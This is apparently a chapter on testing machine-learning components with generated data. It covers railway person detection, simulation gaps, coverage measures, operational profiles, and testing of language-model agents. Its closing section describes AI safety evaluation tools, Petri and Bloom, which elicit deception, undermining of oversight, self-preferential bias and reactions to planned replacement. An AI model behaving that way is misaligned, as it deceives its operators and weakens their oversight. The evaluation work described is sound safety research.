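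The correlation for fog is 0.349, so the artificial fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. That is too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph unusual conditions. A railway that chose a supplier by its results in artificial fog might well choose the wrong one. The overall correlation of 0.759 may also partly reflect "accuracy on the line", the general pattern that models which score higher on ordinary images also score higher on unusual ones. A fair check would test whether the corruption scores predict the real results better than the scores on clear images do, because otherwise the developer gains nothing by adding the corruptions.

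### Finding failures that really happen

A component trained on real photographs faces a new distribution when it is tested in a simulator, even if the simulated weather is clear. The difference between its performance on synthetic and real data is called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers also use the term for the loss of accuracy when a model trained on synthetic data is used on real data. In testing, the gap can cause false alarms, where the component fails in the simulator but works in reality, and false confidence, where it works in the simulator but fails in reality.

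Both happened in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). The researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and built a matching simulator. One driving system steered directly from camera images, which it had learned to do from real laps of the first track. The other used a lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. They ran each system in up to four ways:

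- Simulation: the car and everything it sees are simulated.
- Vehicle in the loop: the real car moves, but the driving system receives simulated images or lidar data.
- Mixed reality: the real car moves and uses its own sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- Reality: the car, the track and the obstacles are all real.

All runs on the easiest track succeeded. The table gives the failures in the harder scenarios, where a failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane.

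| Scenario | Driving system | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacle on a bend | Lidar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the bend, the simulator wrongly predicted that the camera system would fail and the lidar system would pass, so a developer relying on it would have repaired the wrong system. In the unfamiliar room, the camera system passed every simulated run but failed every real one, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the change in the room's appearance.

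The simulated car also moved inaccurately, with left turns about 45% too tight. Putting the real car in the loop corrected the movement, but the camera system still failed all five runs on the bend, so the images were the likely cause. For the lidar system, the researchers found the cause by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles, after which it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated lidar had been too clean to reproduce the real sensor's errors.

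Mixed reality matched the failure counts in every scenario, and the lidar system hit obstacles at the same place as in reality. But four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%, so the matching counts do not show that the rates are equal. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with an industrial simulator. The result is good evidence that real sensor data matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter.

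Developers can avoid some false alarms by using results from simulated clear weather as a baseline. Suppose the railway component finds 99% of people in real clear weather, 93% in simulated clear weather and 80% in simulated snow. If the two effects simply add up, about 6 points of the loss come from the simulator and 13 from the simulated snow. Without the baseline, a tester would attribute all 19 points to the snow. The baseline cannot correct false confidence, because it doesn't show what the simulated snow lacks, such as flakes that melt on the lens.

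*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes changing one condition at a time in this way as using synthetic data as a probe. The review found that researchers have explored this use much less than training on synthetic data. It also reports that adding variety to synthetic training images often improves results on real images more than adding realism does. That finding doesn't carry over directly to testing, because training on strange colours and lighting can teach a detector to ignore both, but the same colours in a test may cause failures that never occur outside it. Hofmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how faithfully the simulation represents the real conditions.

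It is safest to treat a simulated failure as a suggestion for a real test. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to select cases and then ran them with a real car on a test track. Their results supported the idea that simulation can identify worthwhile track tests. With this approach, a false alarm wastes only some track time. Cases that pass in simulation but would fail in reality are harder to catch, because nobody takes a case to the track if it passed in the simulator. A tester can look for them by also running a random sample of the simulated passes on the track.

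### Estimating a failure rate

Few studies measure whether simulated and real tests produce the same pass or fail result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality for driving systems. Of these, 107 compared the output of sensors or perception models, and 96 compared vehicle behavior. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported how often systems passed, failed or had to hand over control. Making simulated images more realistic may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error may determine whether it brakes soon enough.

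The survey recommends running the same scenes in simulation and in reality and publishing all four combinations of results. Suppose a railway does this for 100 scenes with a person on the track:

| | Detected in reality | Missed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in simulation | 84 | 6 |
| Missed in simulation | 6 | 4 |

The component misses 10% of people both in simulation and in reality, but the misses are mostly different. The simulator reproduced only four of the ten real misses, and its other six misses did not occur in reality. The rates match partly by luck and could easily differ with another mix of scenes. Scenes that a search program picked because they cause failures are even less suitable for estimating a failure rate.

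Paired runs can also correct a simulator's estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a method that combines a few expensive real tests with many cheap simulated ones. Let F be the result of a real test and G the result of simulating the same scene. The tester has n scenes with both results and k further scenes with only simulated results. The estimate of average real performance is

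(average of F over the n pairs) + β · (average of G over the k further scenes − average of G over the n pairs)

where β is a weight calculated from the pairs. Suppose the component finds the person in 88% of 200 real scenes and in 80% of their simulated copies, but in only 78% of 20,000 further simulated scenes. The 200 scenes were apparently a little easier than usual. With β = 0.56, the estimate falls from 88% to about 86.9%.

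The variance of the estimate is

(Var(F) / n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. The 200 real tests alone have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If ρ is 0.7, the simulated scenes reduce this to about 1.6 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real tests would. If ρ is 0.3, they reduce it only to 2.2 points. Luo and colleagues also train a small model on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one, which can raise the correlation but uses up pairs.

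A simulator that is consistently too pessimistic does not bias the method's estimate, because the real tests set the level and the simulation only adjusts it. If simulated results barely correlate with real ones, β is near zero and the estimate stays close to the average of the real tests. However, the real and simulated scenes must come from the same mix of operating conditions. If the 200 real scenes come from summer and the 20,000 simulated ones from winter, the correction measures the difference between the seasons.

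The method also helps least with rare failures. Luo and colleagues aim to estimate average performance and leave extreme cases to other methods. If the component misses one person in 10,000, the 200 real scenes will almost certainly contain no misses. Without real failures to compare with the simulated ones, the tester cannot calculate the correlation, however many scenes the simulator produces.

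## Which conditions to test, and what a pass proves

Even if a simulator's results match the real railway, the tester has to choose which scenes to generate. Including every condition on the railway's list, however rare, helps the tester find weaknesses. To estimate how often the component will fail in service, the tester needs the conditions in the same proportions as trains meet them, or has to correct for the difference afterwards.

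### Covering conditions and their combinations

Coverage is the share of the specified conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a test includes. Covering conditions individually takes few scenes. If the railway lists ten conditions with four levels each, four scenes are enough, because each scene can use a different level of every condition. But those four scenes might not include combinations such as snow at dusk.

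Pairwise coverage requires every pair of levels from two different conditions to appear together in at least one scene. With three conditions of two levels each, four scenes achieve this:

| Scene | Weather | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Near | Dark |
| 2 | Clear | Far | Bright |
| 3 | Fog | Near | Bright |
| 4 | Fog | Far | Dark |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. The scenes omit four of the eight full combinations, including a nearby person in dark clothing in fog. The reduction in scenes grows quickly with the number of conditions. Covering the 720 pairs from the railway's ten conditions takes at least 16 scenes, and in practice a few dozen are enough, whereas covering every full combination takes more than a million.

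*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage more generally as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set. Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2. Valid combinations are those that can actually occur. The tester has to divide continuous quantities such as distance into ranges before measuring coverage. Coverage does not depend on how often a combination appears, so one image of snow at dusk counts as much as a thousand.

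### Whether pairs are enough for a learned component

Software engineers use pairwise testing because they expect most faults to depend on only one or two settings. If a program crashes whenever the printer is offline and the file is empty, one test of that pair will reveal the fault. A learned component may fail only some of the time under the same conditions. If it misses 10% of people in snow at dusk, it will pass a single test of that pair nine times out of ten. A few dozen scenes can therefore cover every pair of conditions but provide very little evidence of how reliably the component handles any of them.

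The tester can instead measure each pair on hundreds of images. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) did this, then tried to predict the results for larger combinations. It used four vision models and one language model. The main experiment tested each model under three alterations, such as brightness, zoom and blur, at levels from 0 (none) to 5. That gives 216 combinations: one with no alteration, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. The team measured accuracy on the 91 with at most two alterations and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy on the other 125.

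If the alterations acted independently, a model that stays right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three alterations, each applied alone, would stay right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three together. The random forest can also learn that some pairs of alterations reduce accuracy more than this calculation predicts.

The team reports an error of less than 7% for predictions averaged over groups of combinations. More than 90% of the predictions for single combinations were off by no more than ten percentage points, but this count includes the 91 combinations the forest was trained on. Where all three alterations were at level 3 or higher, the average prediction was off by as much as 10.9 points. Predictions for four alterations were about as accurate as those for three.

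Tests on pairs of conditions evidently provide much of the information about average accuracy, at least for alterations made by formula. But with an error of seven points, a model predicted to be 95% accurate could really be 88% accurate, and that error is too large for a safety decision. Arif and colleagues also warn that the method can misjudge a model that fails only when three conditions coincide, and they suggest measuring some triples as well.

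The approach would be practical for the railway. If each of its ten conditions has one ordinary level and three difficult ones, the railway would need 436 tests, made up of 30 single changes, 405 pairs of changes, and one test on the unaltered scenes. The experiments stopped at four simultaneous changes, so it is unknown whether pairs can predict the effect of ten.

A combinatorial test also gives a misleading overall score. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) chose test images for an object detector to cover every pair, triple or quadruple of labels. None of these sets reproduced the detector's accuracy on randomly chosen images. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that such testing cannot confirm a developer's accuracy figure. That is true of the raw score, but engineers can still use combinatorial tests for their intended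 purpose of finding combinations that a system handles badly.

### Coverage inside the model

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which researchers once hoped would measure how thoroughly a test exercised a network. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs. On three networks that classify digits, the 10,000 standard test images together reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage, which suggested that ordinary tests left much of a network unexamined.

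High coverage turned out to be easy to reach and a poor guide to quality. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 randomly picked digit images, with small adjustments, gave complete coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, some of the sets with an added objective of activating more neurons. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only two of 64 comparisons, and it correlated with finding fewer in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

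The errors in this study came from adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool a network, so the result might differ for snow or fog. Harel-Canada and colleagues advise against using the measure as a goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. Their advice seems right, since a tester could raise coverage without learning anything about the railway.

For models that use tabular data, *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) proposes a measure that doesn't require access to the model's neurons. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the model, then generates equal numbers of test rows for each path through the tree. One path in a hospital's tree might be "over 80, lives alone, two earlier admissions". The test rows cover the different rules the model seems to follow, provided the tree imitates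 it well. But the equal numbers again don't reflect how common each kind of patient is.

### Starting from known ways of failing

Defect-based testing starts with the kinds of mistake engineers already expect. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts it from ordinary software, where testers look for recurring faults such as division by zero. A defect class is a general kind of failure, and a defect model is a specific instance that guides the search for test cases. On the railway, the defect class might be "misses people who blend into the background" and the defect model "a grey coat against ballast at 200 metres".

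Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of combinations or sensitivity to noise, and identify which defects it can reveal.
2. Apply it to the existing test set. If the result falls short of the target, add new examples.
3. Run the component on the new examples. If its score falls, they have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

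The second step needs some judgement. A coverage program may output a request for an image with sun, snow and a rainbow. Sahu and Carlan advise filtering such requests by how likely the conditions are and how hard the images are to obtain.

They tried the process on a component that recognises stop signs and on one that marks railway track in images, starting with 8,500 images for the track. Both components scored lower on the enlarged test sets, and the researchers take this as evidence that the new examples were useful. The evidence is incomplete, because invalid images also lower the score. A picture so full of artificial noise that nobody could find the track would pass step 3, so people have to check the examples the process keeps.

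Defect-based testing works well on a small budget when engineers know how similar components have failed. It cannot target kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, so Sahu and Carlan add monitors that restrict the component when it receives unfamiliar data in service. The final score is also a poor estimate of the failure rate, because the tester chose examples to lower the score.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

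An operational profile gives the probability of each operating condition in actual use. Suppose the railway's profile covers only the weather when a person is on the track. All the figures are invented.

| Weather | Probability | Miss rate | Probability × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0045 |

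The component misses 0.45% of people in service. The plain average of the three miss rates is about 4%, nine times as high, and would be correct only for a railway where all three kinds of weather were equally common. If the railway tolerates misses of up to 1%, the component passes on the in-service rate but would fail on the plain average.

In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues use the same weighted sum as the earlier safety-benchmark formula, but for any list of conditions and without a separate term for harm. They call a condition "triggering" if the probability of an error under it exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, snow is a triggering condition. It accounts for 44% of the misses but only 2% of encounters, so the railway should look there first for improvements.

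When every miss counts equally, a single rare condition adds little to the overall risk. A condition with a probability of one in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the miss rate, even if the component misses everyone. Moustafa and colleagues also say that even small errors in rare groups can significantly raise the overall risk, but their formula doesn't support this when misses count equally. Rare conditions matter to the total when there are many of them, when their errors do much more harm, or when the tolerance is very small.

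A tester who has used the wrong proportions can often correct the result with importance weighting, as in the driving tests with dangerous virtual vehicles. Each example's weight is p/q, where p is the probability of its condition in service and q is that condition's share of the test. Suppose the tester generates 1,000 images for each kind of weather, and the component misses 1 person in clear weather, 20 in fog and 100 in snow. Each kind makes up a third of the test, so the weights are 2.7 for clear weather, 0.24 for fog and 0.06 for snow. The weighted misses add up to 2.7 + 4.8 + 6.0 = 13.5. Dividing by the 3,000 images gives 0.0045 misses per image, as before.

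Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of common examples. The single miss in clear weather contributes a fifth of the estimate. With no such misses the estimate would have been 0.0036, and with three it would have been 0.0063. Either could easily have happened by chance.

The standard solution, known as Neyman allocation, is to make the number of images in each group proportional to

p · √(m(1 − m))

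where m is the group's miss rate, which the tester first estimates in a small trial. Of 10,000 images, about 6,200 would show clear weather, 2,500 fog and 1,300 snow. The standard error is then about 0.046 percentage points, compared with 0.067 for 10,000 random encounters. A random sample would have to be more than twice as large to do as well. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this allocation but print the formula without the square root. In this example, their version would put 42% of the images in snow and lose almost all of the benefit.

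Importance weighting also fails for most examples found by search, because nobody knows q, the probability that the search would arrive at a particular image. A search program chooses each image based on the previous results and stops when the component fails, so q depends on the starting point, the step size and the component itself. As with the digit classifier, the search's success rate therefore isn't a failure rate for the component. Even adaptive stress testing gives a probability only for the failure it finds.

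The tester can still use a search result to choose a condition in which to measure the miss rate. Suppose the search finds an image in which the component misses a person in wet snow and low sun on a left-hand curve. Weather and track records show that this combination occurs in one encounter in 5,000. The tester then generates random scenes with this combination, without searching for failures, and measures a miss rate of 30%, which the failing image alone could not provide. The combination therefore adds 0.0002 × 0.30 = 0.00006 to the overall miss rate, a little over 1% of the total.

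### A probability for every situation

A real profile has to cover far more than three kinds of weather. In the September 2026 technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock proposes a way to build one, with automatic trains as the main example. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, where an ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain, their properties and the relations between them.

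The list divides the domain into classes. A track, for instance, has a category, a number of sections, and a length, curvature and direction for each section. Lengths fall into ranges such as "short" and "long". Each combination of these choices is an abstract test case, and every real situation belongs to exactly one of them.

Wiesbrock uses what he calls the uniformity hypothesis to decide how finely to divide the domain. Engineers should keep splitting a class until the component is likely to have the same failure rate throughout it. If the component misses people in grey coats more often than people in orange vests, the engineers have to split the class by clothing.

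The engineers next assign probabilities. They begin with each property on its own, such as how often it snows, and take the figures from statistics offices, weather tables or web searches. They then add the dependencies. Suppose 40% of operating hours are cold and it snows in 5% of them all. If the two were independent, 3% of hours would be both warm and snowy. The engineer adds the rule that it doesn't snow in warm weather, and an algorithm finds probabilities that obey the rule and keep the original totals:

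| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 35% | 40% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

In this small table, the totals and the rule allow only one answer. Larger tables have many possible answers, and the algorithm selects the one that follows the stated dependency most closely. Engineers can also specify looser relations, such as afternoons tending to be warmer or high-speed lines tending to be straighter, and decide how much random variation to allow around them. They don't have to enter a probability for every combination by hand, which would be impossible for a large domain.

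A program then samples test cases from the model. It might first pick a freight line, which has a probability of 0.4 in the example, then three to seven track sections with lengths and curves that suit the line. It adds weather, signals, stations, woods, and cars on two crossing roads. Finally, it picks a number from each range, so a "fast" car, at 50 to 150 km/h, might drive at 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene.

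Wiesbrock gives two rules for when to stop testing. The first aims for an estimate of a chosen precision d:

n ≥ (z/d)² · p̂

where p̂ is the observed failure rate and z depends on the confidence level. The rule breaks down when the component has made no errors, because p̂ is then zero and the required number of tests is zero too. The rule of three is safer in that case.

The second rule is more useful. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developers expect. The number of tests is

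n ≥ (a · √(p(1 − p)) + b · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where a depends on the accepted risk of failing a good component and b on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Suppose the railway accepts a miss rate of 1%, the supplier expects 0.5%, and both risks are 5%. Then a and b are each 1.645, and the railway needs about 3,130 scenes with a person on the track. The component passes if it misses at most 22.

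If the profile is right and the generated scenes are as difficult as real ones, a component that missed 1% of people would have only about a 5% chance of passing under this rule. Stricter standards require many more scenes. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement to detect 99.9999% of people, for which the same calculation gives about 32 million scenes.

A component can also perform acceptably on average but badly for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, the limit is one miss in 100 million encounters. The component misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion encounters and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the limit, although dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. He would apply the limit to each group separately, which requires enough test cases for each.

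### If the list or the probabilities are wrong

There is some evidence that a rough profile is better than none. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a pedestrian classifier whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every class equal weight produced results clearly different from that figure. Sets based on estimated probabilities came closer to it, and adding the dependencies brought them closer still. But all the images came from the model's training data, and the results were compared with the developer's own figure. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover the average of a known collection, but not that engineers can estimate the probabilities for a street or a railway line well enough.

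The train example shows how much guesswork may be involved. Where Wiesbrock has no figures, he often treats all options as equally likely. He does this with car speeds, leaving out that drivers slow down near a crossing. His argument that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none goes too far if readers take the result for a measured rate. In the weather example, equal probabilities would overestimate the miss rate ninefold, but they could underestimate it for a component that did worst in clear weather.

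Testers can at least find out which guesses matter. If snow accounts for 6% of encounters instead of 2%, at the expense of clear weather, the miss rate rises from 0.45% to about 0.85%. The component still meets a limit of 1%, so the railway doesn't need a very accurate figure for snow, though it would if the limit were 0.5%. Reporting the result for a range of profiles, as the National Academies propose for probabilities in safety benchmarks, is more honest than reporting a single number.

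Wiesbrock's method can also reweight old test results to fit a new profile, but only if the old tests include every class that occurs with more than negligible probability. No weight can supply a result for a class with no examples. The same problem affects the whole list if it is incomplete. Let u be the probability of meeting a situation that belongs to no class, and r the measured miss rate for the rest. The true miss rate then lies between

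(1 − u) · r and (1 − u) · r + u

If r is 0.45% and u is 0.1%, the true rate may be as high as 0.55%, which is tolerable for many purposes. But to meet a target of one miss in a million, the railway would have to show that unlisted situations make up less than a millionth of all encounters, and the list provides no evidence of that.

Classes that are too broad cause a similar error. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly ever divide a domain finely enough to make the failure rate constant within every class. Variation within a class does no harm if the test scenes have the same mix as real ones. But a generator that chooses clothing at random may show too few grey coats, and the estimated failure rate in snow will then be too low even if the probability of snow is exactly right. So far, a research project has used a rudimentary model to generate railway scenes for an object detector. Wiesbrock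 plans a thorough trial on a real AI system next.

### The limit on novelty

No profile can give a probability for a kind of object that nobody has thought of. Engineers can add a novelty detector, which is meant to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything the component has learned, but they can test the detector only on objects they know about. The National Academies committee concluded that the test results are valid only if the known novelties are a representative sample of future ones, and that nobody can check this before the system goes into service.

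One reply, which the committee suggests, is to train the detector on different numbers of unusual objects, test it on others and extrapolate the results. Suppose the railway collects forty kinds of object and keeps ten for testing. The detector misses 30% of these after training on ten kinds, 20% after twenty and 15% after thirty, so the engineers might expect training on more kinds to reduce misses further. But if all forty kinds stand upright beside the track, that prediction may be badly wrong for a worker lying on a low cart.

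Holding objects back by date would imitate real surprises better. The railway could develop the detector with objects reported before 2022 and test it on kinds that first appeared later. Those later kinds really did surprise someone, although future surprises may still differ from past ones.

The committee also recommends that a separate team decide what test data to collect. As a further check, several teams can write the requirements independently. The committee regards close agreement among the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But as with the two hazard lists, teams with similar training may agree because they have overlooked the same things.

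Monitoring in service is the only reply that provides evidence about novelties as they arrive, but automatic detectors can miss them too. The committee explains that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If everyone in the training images is upright, a network may never learn to represent posture and may mistake a person lying down for part of the track. The railway therefore also needs reports from drivers and track workers, who can notice objects that the detector missed.

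A trial period with drivers in control lets the railway collect such reports before it relies on the component. Suppose the drivers log 50,000 encounters, and five kinds of object appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind of object at about 5 in 50,000, or one in 10,000. This measures how often new kinds of object appear on the actual line, which no generator can do. The estimate remains valid only while new objects keep arriving at the same rate, and a maintenance firm that puts two hundred new carts on the line in one week would change that rate.

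## Generated tests for language models and agents

Suppose the railway also uses a language model to handle refund requests. A language model is a network that is trained on text and produces its answers a piece at a time. If it can use software tools to look up bookings, cancel tickets and send money, it is an agent. Each of its actions can change what the passenger writes next and what the booking system contains.

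Such a component is harder to test than a camera in two respects. The railway's engineers knew they had gathered their images between April and October, so they could tell that snow was missing. Developers of language models disclose little about their vast training collections, so a tester often can't tell whether a refund request written in verse is out of distribution or resembles thousands of training examples. It is also impossible to list every possible input. Even if a passenger had only five possible replies at each of ten turns, the conversation could go 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, different ways.

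Testers can generate inputs of a chosen kind by using templates to vary problems with known answers, simulated users to hold conversations, and language models to invent whole situations.

### Renumbered problems

A template is a question with blanks that a program fills in. The railway could use this one:

"[Name] buys n tickets at p pounds each and has a voucher for d pounds. What does [name] pay?"

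The answer is always n · p − d, so the program can calculate it, which solves the oracle problem. If n runs from 2 to 20, p from 5 to 50 and d from 1 to 9, the template gives 19 × 46 × 9 = 7,866 questions without changing the name, but they all test the same two steps of arithmetic.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generated new versions of problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. The results of the language models of the time varied between versions of the same problem, and their accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a sentence irrelevant to the answer lowered accuracy further.

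A drop like this can mean that a model had memorised the published questions, or that the new numbers are harder to work with, much as the new photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet were harder to recognise. To separate these explanations, a tester can write new problems with numbers of the same size as those in the published questions and compare scores on the two sets.

The 2024 result does not describe current models' mathematical ability well. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's First Exam* that models have since performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest. But their own test shows that small variations still cause mistakes, even on questions most people find easy.

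### Right once and right every time

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. All five reached 100% on the lenient version of the family score, which requires only one success in four.

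Requiring four correct answers in a row explains much of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The stricter score shows how the mistakes are spread. A model that always failed the same 3% of families and never failed the others would score 97% on both measures, and its users could learn which questions to avoid. The top models' mistakes are evidently more scattered than that, but they have some pattern, since 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

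Occasional mistakes add up when an agent's task has many steps. If a refund takes 20 steps, each step goes right 97% of the time, and any mistake makes the refund fail, only about 54% of refunds succeed.

The 85.8% does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam therefore targets known weaknesses, like the image sets built from photographs that models misclassify, and everyday questions are probably easier for models.

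### Simulated users

An agent that handles airline refunds has to ask for missing details, apply the company's rules and cope with customers who change their minds. A list of single questions can't test this, so in tau-bench, a widely used test for agents, a second language model plays the customer. It receives private instructions about what the customer wants and knows, and it talks to the agent, which has company rules and tools for changing orders. A program then marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. In a later version, tau²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system, for example by restarting their phone when the agent asks.

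This is a closed-loop test, so the simulated customer's mistakes can change the agent's result. For example, a customer instructed to mention a discount card only if the agent asks might mention it in the first message. An agent that would have forgotten to ask would then pass anyway. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore scores the simulated user separately on how well it follows its instructions. It does not measure how closely the simulated user behaves like a person.

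*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong, and these differences could change how often the agent succeeded. Many of them also rated the agent more generously afterwards than the people did. The automatic pass-or-fail result missed part of what people cared about in the conversation.

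*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can make agents look either better or worse than they are, so a tester can't treat the results as an upper limit. The researchers asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do tau-bench's retail tasks. Compared with these results, tests with simulated users overestimated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

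Because these opposite errors can cancel out, an agent's total score with simulated users can match its score with real people by chance, as in the railway's paired scenes. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent could pass the test and still serve these customers badly.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent quickly. To estimate how often the agent will satisfy passengers, the railway could give a few hundred tasks to both simulated users and people who resemble its passengers, then correct the results of a larger simulation, as Sim2Val does for driving. The railway should be more cautious if the agent's developers also trained it with simulated users, as some now do, because an agent trained on customers who volunteer every detail may never have learned to ask for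 missing information.

### Scenarios that models write

Some of the situations that matter most are too unusual to appear in a list of customer tasks. For example, the refund agent might find evidence that its supervisor is stealing, or learn that the railway plans to replace it. People can write such scenarios by hand, but this is slow, and published scenarios may end up in the next model's training data.

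In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates much of the work of testing models in simulated situations. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. A model called the auditor then simulates the setting and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. Judge models score each conversation on several safety-related qualities, and Anthropic has people review the most worrying transcripts. In a first trial with 14 models and 111 descriptions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

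Petri is meant for finding kinds of bad behaviour. To measure how readily a known kind appears, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built a second program with four stages. Take self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it has to choose:

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour would show itself.
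2. Ideation: it writes many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. In one, a company might ask the model under test to choose between three AI systems, one of which is itself. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user, the instructions and any tools.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, adapting to what the tested model does. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
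4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

If 12 of 100 transcripts score at least 7, the rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%.

The rate depends on the judge, so Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 models score them too. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was closest at the two ends of the scale, which matters most for a rate based on a threshold. With only 40 transcripts, though, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably favoured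 them. Because each correlation combines 12 behaviours, a judge with a high score could still be good at recognising flattery and poor at recognising sabotage. Labelling some transcripts of a new behaviour before measuring it would help check for this.

A second check tested whether Bloom could distinguish a model given secret instructions to behave oddly, in one of ten ways, from the same model without the instructions. It succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom's result was correct. This is a fairly easy test, though, because instructed behaviour may be more obvious than a habit that a model has picked up in training.

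Bloom's weakest point is its generator, because results can depend on which models write the scenarios and play the user. For one of the odd behaviours, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points with most models playing the user, but by only one point with GPT-5. In a separate experiment on political questions, how slanted the questions were depended on which model wrote the scenarios. A Bloom result is therefore meaningful only with its full settings, which Gupta and colleagues ask people to publish.

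Bloom writes its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the elicitation rate, like the success rate of an image search, doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The railway can use a rate of 12% to compare how easily two models are provoked under the same settings, but not to predict how many of its passengers will encounter the behaviour.

### Models that recognise the test

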